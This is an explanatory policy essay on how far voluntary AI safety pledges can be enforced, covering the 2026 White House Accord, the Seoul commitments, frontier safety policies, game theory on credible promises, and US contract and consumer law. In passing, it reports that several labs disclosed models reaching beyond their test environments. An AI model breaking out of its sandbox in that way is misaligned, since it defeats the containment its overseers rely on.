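# AI safety commitments without an enforcer: what can be enforced, and what open-source licenses and codes of conduct suggest about the rest

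## The promises AI companies have made, and what would count as enforcing them

In AI policy, a voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law required the company to make. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models, have made such promises to the White House, at an international summit, and in their own published policies. For most of these promises, the companies specified neither who may complain about a breach nor any penalty for one.

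The most recent promise is the White House Accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted two pages, one of them for the signatures. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, which also relays reports that Zuckerberg wrote the draft.

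Each company promised four things. First, it will run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. Second, an internal team will check that the controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator will check the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board will receive everyone's reports and see that problems get fixed.

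Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The same afternoon, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson describing it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. The page states no consequence for a company that ignores the Accord, and *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) opens with this gap.

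The published wording of the pledge gives no signatory any right to inspect another or to complain about it. The companies agreed only to meet regularly and update their standards and best practices. Remarks around the signing suggested a stronger arrangement. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", and Musk, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, spoke of "grading each other's homework". That would have been an enforcement mechanism of a sort, because a rival laboratory has both the expertise to spot a breach and a motive to report it.

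For two months the Accord had no deadlines either. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed on deadlines with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

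Opinion on the Accord divides roughly by what people compare it with. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but listed questions it leaves open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Associated Press reported in CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised them before.

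### The earlier promises

The first large set dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, Nvidia and IBM among them, and Apple followed in 2024. There were eight commitments:

1. to test models before release by internal and external "red-teaming", that is, by having people attack a system on purpose to find its faults;
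2. to work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. to invest in security that protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, such as watermarks;
6. to report publicly on the capabilities, limits and proper uses of models;
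7. to give priority to research on societal risks;
8. to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

How easily a commitment can be checked depends a good deal on its verb. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had failed to "work toward" something, or had given research too little priority. The reporting commitment is the best example of one that can be checked. It called for companies to publish a report on every significant new public release within its scope, including the safety evaluations they had carried out, and anyone can look online for the report. But the scope was oddly narrow, since many of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the leading ones of mid-2023.

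The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The change of president did not end them, because they were company promises rather than government orders. It is unclear whether a state law such as California's SB 53 covers substantially the same issues and so ends the commitments, and nobody is responsible for deciding.

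The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came next, on 21 May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. A few others, including Nvidia, joined later. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised to put someone inside the company in charge of this work and to be open about it with outsiders, with exceptions for security and sensitive commercial information. Each was to publish a safety framework on these lines before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

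One Seoul clause goes further than anything in the Accord. Each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk below its threshold. The wording is definite, but each company sets its own threshold, so how much the clause forbids depends on a number or description that the company will write later.

Those later documents are the frontier safety policies, in which companies publish their own rules for testing and safeguarding their most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta and xAI have published their own. Most work in about the same way. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and decides what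 test results would show that a model has the capability or is close to it. It then lists the safeguards such a model needs and says what must wait until they are ready, which may be release, wider use inside the company, or further training.

Under a typical clause in OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model that reaches the level the company calls "High" must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. An internal advisory group reviews the case, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The same version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

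Companies keep rewriting these policies, so any quoted clause needs a date. Google DeepMind's policy reached its third version in September 2025 and Anthropic's in February 2026, and either company may have changed the wording since. Anthropic's first version committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The third no longer includes a promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

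The public cannot read at least one recent promise. In August 2026, AI companies and the government agreed on another voluntary framework, separate from the Accord. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was withholding the text. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, beginning with which models it covers.

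### Six questions to ask of a promise

An enforcement mechanism is an arrangement that lets someone other than the party that made a promise establish that it was broken and impose a consequence. This definition is more useful than a broader one that covers anything from a court judgment to bad press. We can tell whether a promise has such a mechanism by asking six questions.

1. **Is the term definite enough for a company to breach it?** "Publish a report with each major release" is. "Prioritize research" is probably not.
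2. **Can an outsider see a breach?** A missing report is visible to everyone. A skipped test inside a laboratory is visible only to the staff, unless one of them talks.
3. **Who may complain?** It might be a regulator, a customer, a competitor, a shareholder, an employee, or nobody. Lawyers call the right to bring a particular complaint before a court "standing".
4. **To whom?** Someone has to be able to receive the complaint and decide it, and that someone should not be the company.
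5. **With what consequence?** This could be a fine, damages, an order to stop, or the loss of a licence or a membership.
6. **Can the promisor rewrite the rule first?** If a company can amend a policy on Monday and do on Tuesday what the old text forbade, it has broken nothing.

Some of these questions matter more than others. If a term is too vague to breach, the answers to the rest hardly matter, whereas an auditor or a whistleblower can sometimes reveal breaches that are hard to see. A company's power to rewrite its commitments also varies in degree. A company that must announce changes in advance and give reasons at least exposes itself to argument, unlike one that can edit a web page overnight.

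Bad publicity does not count as enforcement on this definition. Reputation does influence companies, and Trump's case for the Accord rested on it: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". But the harm he described follows from an accident, so a company could break every term and avoid that harm, or keep every term and still suffer it through bad luck. Reputation may still be a good reason to expect companies to keep their word, but it is not a mechanism that responds to the breach itself.

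### The test applied to the auditor clause

The Accord's most promising clause for enforcement is the one on outside auditors, because it involves someone other than the company. According to the text printed in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

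Since December, part of this promise has been definite enough to breach. A company that has hired no auditor by 1 January 2027 will have missed its date. The rest is much looser. The published clause has no test of independence, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called a giant loophole, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a stricter rule. The words "as intended" are probably a bigger problem, because the intention is the company's own. An auditor could find that feeble controls were operating as their designers intended, and the company would have kept its promise in full.

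Outsiders will probably learn when a company hires an auditor, since companies tend to announce such things. But they won't see the findings, which matter most, because those go to the board committee and neither the clause nor the December schedule provides for publishing them.

The Accord gives nobody in particular the right to complain. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology, so they had beneficiaries in mind, but they gave those beneficiaries no role. There is also no obvious place to take a complaint. The board committee is part of the company. The Super Intelligence Force has met the signatories and agreed dates with them, which is a form of supervision, and it may well ask them difficult questions in January, but the Accord gives it no power to rule that a company is in breach.

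The Accord's text sets no consequences for breaking it. Officials could still use the government's many other powers to make things difficult for a company that embarrassed them, and Conner's title describes the separate, unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system. But officials could also use those powers against a company that had kept the Accord, and could spare one that had broken it, so this leverage comes from the government's general discretion and not from the promise.

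*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives close to the full text of the Accord, and that wording contains no procedure for amending the Accord or leaving it. A company would seldom need one, because it writes the controls that the auditor examines and can rewrite them without changing the Accord.

So the hiring date is the only term in the clause that a company could visibly breach, and there is no consequence for breaching it. That is still an improvement on September, when there was no date.

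### Unenforceable rules and unenforced ones

Grouping the Accord with all the other rules that people break without being punished would confuse two situations. A rule is unenforceable when no one has the right to take a breach to a court, regulator or tribunal, and unenforced when somebody has the power to enforce it but seldom does. The two look alike because both involve breaches without penalties.

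Open-source software offers a clear example of a rule that mostly goes unenforced. A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), lets anyone copy and change a program, on condition that those who distribute it offer its source code on the same terms. Because the programmers keep their copyright, a company that ships the program inside a television and refuses to hand over the source is copying their work without a license. The copyright owners could sue, but mostly they do not. Even so, the answers to the six questions favor enforcement: the duty is fairly definite, a buyer can ask for the source and see whether it arrives, the owner has standing to sue, a court can hear the case and award a remedy, and the company cannot rewrite a license that other people granted it.

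Codes of conduct in software projects, which are written rules about how contributors should treat one another, fall in between. A project usually has moderators who can take a complaint, delete a comment or ban the offender. They usually have no court to back them, and they may be volunteers who are reluctant to act. Still, the person who decides is normally not the person complained about.

Many of the AI companies' promises have no owner who could sue over a breach and no moderator who could ban the company. Under a typical frontier safety policy, the company writes the rule, judges whether its model has crossed the threshold, and can amend the text. The nearest equivalent in software would be a project where a contributor accused of breaking the code of conduct is the only moderator and can also change the rules.

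This limits what the older cases can predict. Even if most companies obeyed copyleft licenses when hardly anyone sued, they might be doing so because they know a lawsuit is possible. Codes of conduct are a closer match for the AI promises, but even they have moderators who can enforce them.

An unenforceable promise can also become enforceable without any change to its wording. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to follow their published safety policies and lets the attorney general seek penalties when they do not. The Accord's signatories allowed for something similar when they wrote that it may make sense, over time, to codify their four steps in law.

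## Theory: when a promise is kept although no court will enforce it

People keep many promises that no court would enforce, out of self-interest as well as honesty. Since the 1950s, economists have worked out when keeping such a promise is in the promiser's interest. This depends on a few quantities, such as how likely others are to notice a breach and how much their trust is worth to the promiser. We can at least guess roughly at these for an AI company.

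### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send, it binds nobody, and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much such a message can convey. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not makes a statement about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that when their interests differ, the sender will be vague. In effect, the sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' interests are, the more the message can convey. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show that a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can convey nothing.

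In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) use the example of a job applicant, Sally, to explain why vague claims can be credible when precise ones cannot. Sally wants her employer to think she is somewhat more able than she is. If she could state an exact level of ability, she would inflate it, the employer would discount it, and she would inflate it further. But if the employer distinguishes only a few broad claims, making the next higher one might get her a job she could not handle, so she tells the truth.

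A safety promise is a statement about intentions, and Farrell and Rabin proposed two tests for such statements. A message is "self-committing" if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to do what they said. It is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests when said to a friend the speaker wants to eat with.

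Two business partners can promise each other to work hard and still both slack, even though both would be better off if they kept the promise. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a prisoner's dilemma, each partner gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so a promise to work hard does not change what either of them does.

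In their less bleak example, a stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by doing the same. But it is not self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would like the other to hunt stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that nobody should believe the promise. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talking would help a good deal anyway, and they noted that people seem to lie less than they should according to game theory.

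The value of mutual pledges depends largely on which of these games the AI companies are playing. If a company would gain by skipping safeguards even while all its rivals kept theirs, pledges are worth little by themselves. If it would prefer to be careful as long as the others were, as in a stag hunt, pledges and regular meetings might do real good. It is hard for outsiders to tell which is the case, because OpenAI's clause letting it adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful would suit either a company in a stag hunt or one looking for an excuse.

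### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how people can make their statements more credible. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer gains nothing by announcing a limit of $16,000. But if the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, they would lose money by exceeding the limit. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more, provided that the seller can see the bet and cannot persuade the third party to cancel it.

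Schelling applied the same idea to promises. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations, and he wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Lenders and customers deal with a company more readily if they have a remedy against it. So an AI company that leaves enforcement out of a safety promise keeps more freedom but gives everyone less reason to believe the promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly defines a credible commitment as one that others believe the actor will follow through on.

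When the law cannot enforce a promise, people can stake their reputations on keeping it. Schelling pointed out that this requires the audience to know both what someone promised and what they did. The framework of August 2026 is unpublished, so the audience cannot know what was promised.

Loopholes also make a promise less credible. Schelling's example was a 1950 announcement by the agency running the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe, that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, which made the plan hard to believe. A country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible" has also promised something that no one can measure. Schelling's remedy was to attach the promise to something visible, even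 if that is not what people care about, as employers do when they pay a salesman by sales rather than by effort. A pledge to publish test results works this way. The goal is a safe model, but outsiders can see whether the company published the results.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) considers agreements without courts or other third parties. Each party stops keeping the agreement if it would gain more now by stopping than it expects to gain by continuing. In a later chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) specifies that the parties themselves judge whether there has been a violation, and that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement.

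Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied this reasoning to companies that promise high quality. They assumed that no government enforces the promise and that managers place no value on honesty. They also assumed that a cheated customer tells every other customer, and that all of them stop buying from the cheat for good. They showed that even this threat may not keep companies honest. Under perfect competition, the price only just covers the cost of good quality, so an honest company has no extra profit to lose when its customers leave, and it will cheat. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for anything above the lowest quality. Honest companies survive only if the price is high enough to give them a continuing profit worth more than one round of cheating.

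AI safety differs from Klein and Leffler's model, in which the cheated customers are the same people who stop buying. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company whose AI the attackers used, and its customers may have been happy to get that AI early. A company loses trust in the economic sense only when people withdraw something it needs, such as their business, labor, investment or political goodwill. Harm to others contributes to that loss only if the people who provide these things care about it.

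### The condition for keeping a promise

The reasoning fits into one inequality. Suppose a company gains an amount G, once, by breaking a promise. With probability p, the people whose trust it needs find out, and from the next period onward it loses L in every period. A period might be a year. The company values a dollar next period at d dollars today, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A patient company has a d close to 1. Its loss if people find out is worth dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which adds up to dL/(1 − d). Since the company faces this loss only with probability p, it keeps the promise if

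G ≤ p × dL/(1 − d).

If detection is certain, this condition is the same as Klein and Leffler's, with different symbols. At an interest rate of 5%, a company in their model cheats only if one period of cheating earns it more than 21 times as much as a period of honesty.

If G = 100 and L = 10, a company with d = 0.9 faces a threatened loss of at most 90. This is less than G, so the company breaks its promise even if it is sure to be caught. A slightly more patient company, with d = 0.95, faces a threatened loss of 190 and keeps its promise if the chance of detection is at least 100/190, or about 0.53.

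### The option to amend

Suppose the company, instead of breaking its promise, announces that it has dropped the rule and then does what the rule forbade. It still gains G, but it loses trust worth R in today's money. The chance of detection makes no difference, because the company hid nothing. The promise now holds only if G is also no larger than R.

With R = 40, it fails in both cases:

| Discount factor d | Loss if caught | Net gain from breaking the promise, if detection is certain | Net gain from amending it openly |
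|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 190 | −90 | 60 |

The patient company in the second row would not break its promise if it were closely watched, but it can gain 60 by rewriting the promise instead.

Better monitoring does not solve this. At d = 0.95, the company prefers a secret breach when the chance of detection is below 40/190, or about 0.21, and prefers to amend the rule when the chance is higher. An auditor who raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore leads the company to abandon the rule openly instead of secretly. The auditor still helps, because an open amendment gives critics, customers and legislators a chance to respond.

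In most cases, R is probably smaller than the loss from getting caught, because a company that amends openly hasn't lied to anyone and can give its reasons. Schelling observed that negotiators who retreat look for an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of what they had committed themselves to. But a company may have good reasons to amend a safety rule, such as finding that a test measures nothing useful or that a safeguard is pointless. If every change hurt the company badly, it would be stuck with its mistakes and would probably write vaguer rules the next time. Ideally, R would be high when the company changes a rule for convenience and low when it changes one because it has learned something. Advance notice and outside review would help people tell the two apart. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of AI governance arrangements, criticizes the companies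 for revising their commitments unilaterally, and Anthropic for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy without consulting safety researchers, government bodies or affected parties.

### What rivalry does

So far G has been fixed, but competitors can change it. If a rival has just released a powerful model, a company that waits for its safeguards to be ready may lose customers. Suppose this raises the gain from breaking the promise from 100 to 200. The patient company, which faces a loss of 190, now breaks its promise even if detection is certain.

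Rivalry can also reduce the other side of the inequality. Fierce price competition cuts the continuing profits that Klein and Leffler thought necessary for honesty, so L falls. R may fall too, because the second company to drop a rule can point to the first. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how, when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Competition could have the opposite effect if customers chose suppliers for their safety and could tell which were safe, but at present they mostly can't.

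Suspicion alone can lead parties to break a promise. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, warned that if developers cannot verify one another's claims, they could enter a "race to the bottom", each cutting corners for a competitive edge. They compared the problem with arms control, where no outside authority can force states to comply. A state that cannot see what its rivals are doing may assume they are cheating and cheat as well. They argued that arms control works best when the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, the weapon seems more horrible than useful, states can check on one another, and few states need to take part. They counted the bans on land mines and blinding lasers among the successes. Early twentieth-century rules on submarines and poison gas failed in wartime, although the states had genuinely wanted restraint.

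States usually punish a violation by abandoning their own restraint. This may deter a state that fears its neighbor's weapons, but it is a poor way to enforce a safety promise. If one AI company drops its safeguards and another responds by dropping its own, the public is at risk from both.

Rivals might try to keep G low by agreeing not to release a certain kind of model until certain safeguards exist. In the United States, such an agreement could violate antitrust law. Brundage and colleagues cite a case in which a society of engineers argued that price competition made engineering unsafe, and the Supreme Court rejected this defense. They think companies could cooperate lawfully on safety with the right procedures, but a pact to slow down is legally riskier than a pact to share testing methods.

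### What auditors and published evidence do

Auditors and published evidence affect p, the chance that the people who could withdraw their trust find out about a breach. This is lower than the chance that somebody finds out. Even if an auditor who reports to the company's own board, as under the Accord, were certain to discover a breach, p could still be close to zero for customers. The board might act on the findings, but then the pressure comes from its sense of duty or fear of a leak.

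Published evidence avoids this problem by letting anyone check, but it cannot help with a vague promise. Brundage and colleagues imagined developers claiming, for example, that they would act in line with society's interests. No records could show a breach of that promise, so p is roughly zero however many auditors the company hires. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) likewise concludes that future commitments need clear definitions and mechanisms for public verification.

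### Whether reputation is enough

There is a reasonable case that the leading AI companies will keep their promises without an enforcer. They are few, and journalists, researchers, competitors and former employees watch them closely, so a visible breach, such as a missing safety report, would soon be widely known. This comes close to Klein and Leffler's assumption that every customer hears about cheating by the next period, which is far-fetched for most industries. A company that sells one family of models to banks, hospitals and governments also risks all of that business at once if it breaks a promise. It also deals with the same officials repeatedly, and Schelling noted that people in continuing relationships protect their reputation with the party they are negotiating with.

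This case is fairly persuasive for ordinary promises in ordinary years, but the largest temptation to break a promise may come late. An AI company might believe that its next model will give it a lasting lead, or will change the economy so much that today's customers hardly matter. G would then be very large, and the company would expect trust to matter for only a few more periods.

Whether the promise holds depends on how long trust will matter to the company. With G = 100, L = 10 and d = 0.95 as before, and detection certain, the threatened loss is 190 if trust will matter forever, and the promise holds. If trust will matter for only five more periods, the loss is about 43, and the promise fails. The company will keep its word only if trust will be valuable for at least 15 more periods. If outsiders can foresee when trust will stop mattering to the company, they have reason to withdraw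 theirs earlier, which leaves the company with even less to lose by breaking its promise. Klein and Leffler's customers similarly refuse to pay for quality they do not expect to get.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether such a decisive moment is likely and whether executives would recognize it. A company that wrongly thinks that moment is near will break its promise just as one that is right would. But many executives may expect to keep needing customers, staff and governments however capable their models become, so the usual reasons to keep a promise would still apply to them. Even so, a good record on small promises is weak evidence about the big one, because an honest company and one waiting for the decisive moment would both have kept the small ones.

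Schelling advised parties who do not trust each other to divide the stakes of their agreement. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep their own money. If they pay in small alternating installments, neither ever risks more than one installment. AI companies can partly apply this method by releasing a model to a few users first, or by publishing evidence at each stage of training. The method is least useful when most of the gain comes from a single step.

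### Costly signals

A company that intends to keep its word would like to prove it. Farrell and Rabin contrast cheap talk with the signals that the economist Michael Spence discussed in 1974, in which people reveal something about themselves by taking a costly action. The action must also be less attractive to someone who is pretending. An able job applicant, for instance, might get more education than a less able one would be willing to get.

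Klein and Leffler explained advertising in a similar way. Advertising cannot be resold, so a company that spends heavily on its brand can recover the money only through years of sales at a good price, and it would lose those sales if it cheated. Customers can therefore take conspicuous spending on a brand as a sign that the company does not plan to cheat.

By this standard, a large budget for safety research is a weak signal that a company will keep a particular promise, because a company planning to break the promise could spend the same amount and get the same publicity. Giving an outside auditor full access and letting the auditor publish the results is more informative, since this hurts a company with something to hide far more than it hurts an honest one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes in the theory of communication: cheap talk, in which people can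 lie freely, and verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold information but cannot lie. Credible audits move a company toward the second extreme, where withholding information starts to look suspicious.

A company could also copy Schelling's house buyer and post a bond. In the worked example, suppose it deposits 60 with a third party and loses the money at once if it amends the rule or if someone detects a breach. Amending would then cost 100, just enough to cancel the gain. A secret breach would no longer be profitable once the chance of detection reached 0.4 for the patient company and about 0.67 for the impatient one. The bond would be an enforcement mechanism created by the company itself. It would need a holder who could not be persuaded to return the money, and someone other than the company to decide whether it had broken the rule.

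### Making the claims verifiable

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* was an early attempt to raise p across the whole industry. It grew out of a workshop in April 2019, and its 59 authors, some then at OpenAI, made ten recommendations. Four concerned institutions: a task force on outside audits, red-teaming, rewards for people who find safety flaws or bias, and sharing information about accidents. Three concerned software, including audit trails that record how a company built and used a system. The other three concerned hardware, and one was for a laboratory to measure in detail the computing power that a single project used. Knowing how much computing a company has used makes a large training run harder to hide.

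Companies have since promised some of this, from red-teaming in 2023 to outside auditors in 2026, but practice is less advanced. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers give deeper access, they usually do so under one-off contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. Even so, government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems in their assessments before release, and the developers then fixed them.

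*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so for now p is limited for anything a company is determined to hide. Findings can also go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so the proposal includes continuous monitoring.

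The 2020 report conceded that verification is not enough and that bodies such as governments must also align developers' incentives with the public interest. In terms of the inequality, detection does little unless the company stands to lose something from a breach. The 2026 proposals would partly address this by having governments require audits when they buy AI systems, which would put contracts at stake and so raise L.

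If an auditor checks a company only against its own policy, the company can pass by weakening the policy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check it against regulations and the industry's best practices as well, which no company can rewrite by itself.

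## Taking a safety promise to court under contract and consumer law

Suppose an AI company's safety policy says it will not release a certain kind of model without certain safeguards. The company releases one without them, criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient whose surgery was postponed as a result wants to sue. The patient could claim breach of contract, arguing that the company owed them what it promised, or deception, arguing that it misled people about what it was doing. The contract claim would almost certainly fail. The deception claim is stronger, but usually a public official has to bring it. The patient might also sue for negligence, which requires no promise, though a lawyer could cite the policy as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

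### Contract law

In American law, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the person making it gets something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. This can be money, work or another promise, but the person must have sought it in return for the promise. An AI company may hope for goodwill when it publishes a safety policy, but it does not ask the public for anything in return. The patient gave the company nothing, so the claim fails for lack of consideration.

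The companies that signed the White House Accord could argue that each made its promise in return for the others', which would count as consideration. But courts will not find a contract where the parties made clear that they did not want legal obligations. A judge would probably infer that the companies did not want them, because the president described the pledge as "morally binding".

A court also needs terms definite enough for it to decide whether the company broke them and what the remedy should be. A promise to publish a safety report with each release would be definite enough. OpenAI's promise of safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm is much harder to apply, because a judge would have to decide what counts as sufficient. The obvious evidence would be the opinion of OpenAI's own advisory group.

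Another difficulty is the company's power to change its safety policy. A promise is illusory, and creates no obligation, if the person making it remains free not to perform, as in "I will sell you my car if I still feel like it in June." Courts do not always treat a policy as illusory because the company can rewrite it at any moment. In 1986, the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that, for as long as its business plans allowed, it would find them other posts if it eliminated their jobs. It withdrew the policy in 1992, and managers sued. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that the promise was not illusory, because the company had to honor it while it was in force. But the company could end the policy after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice, if it did not take away benefits that the managers had already earned.

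If a safety policy somehow counted as a contract, this rule would penalize a company for breaking the policy secretly but allow it to amend the policy openly. A closely watched company already finds open amendment more tempting than a secret breach.

People who gave nothing in exchange for a promise can sometimes enforce it under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. They must show that the promisor should have expected someone to rely on the promise, that they reasonably did, and that it would be unjust not to enforce it. In California the promise must also be clear and unambiguous. Our patient took no action because of the safety policy and had probably never heard of it. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job to join a company because it promised to pause training would have a stronger case, though the court could limit the award to what the engineer lost by relying on the promise.

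Even heavy reliance on a company's statement may not make it enforceable. Ypsilanti, a township in Michigan, gave General Motors tax breaks for its Willow Run plant and sued when the company decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge ordered General Motors to stay because it had said that the investment would keep people employed there. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order in 1993 because it regarded the statements as expressions of hope, of the kind companies usually make when they want a tax break. Many passages in the AI companies' pledges are worded at least as hopefully.

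### Suing on someone else's contract

The patient could also try arguing under contract law that the companies promised one another, or the government, to be careful for the public's benefit. Someone outside a contract can sometimes sue to enforce it as a third-party beneficiary. A software group is suing the television maker Vizio under this doctrine over a copyleft license.

The California Supreme Court set out the current test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must in fact benefit from the contract, and providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, not just a result they knew would follow. Letting the outsider sue must also fit the aims of the contract and what the parties reasonably expected. The Accord's signatories mentioned customers and the public, so the patient might meet the first two requirements if the Accord were a contract at all. The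 third would be the obstacle, because companies that left out every penalty, even for each other, can hardly have expected the whole public to be able to sue them.

Courts have rejected stronger claims than this. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), the federal government paid companies to hire and train unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. When the companies fell short, residents eligible for the jobs sued. The California Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because the government had made the contracts for a broader public purpose and had not meant to give each resident a claim.

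*Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009) is closer still to the AI promises. Employees of Walmart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh and other countries sued over a code of conduct that Walmart had written into its supply contracts. The code set labor standards and provided for inspections, and the workers said Walmart had failed to monitor the factories adequately. A federal appeals court found that Walmart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised to inspect them, so the workers had no promise to enforce.

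Contract law works much better for people who bargain for a safety promise. A bank or government department buying access to a model could require the company to follow its safety policy as it stood on the day of signing, and to pay a refund or damages if it did not. The buyer would have given consideration for the promise and would have standing to sue, and the company could not change the rule by editing a web page. The contract would not help the patient unless it gave outsiders a right to sue.

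### Deception law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal agency for consumer protection, has said since 1983 that a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, that it got anything in exchange for the statement, or that a particular customer lost money. A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

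Consumer law avoids most of the problems with contract. A safety policy on a company's website describes, among other things, how the company behaves. If the company leaves the policy up while doing something else, it misinforms anyone who reads it, whether or not it had a contractual duty to them to follow the policy.

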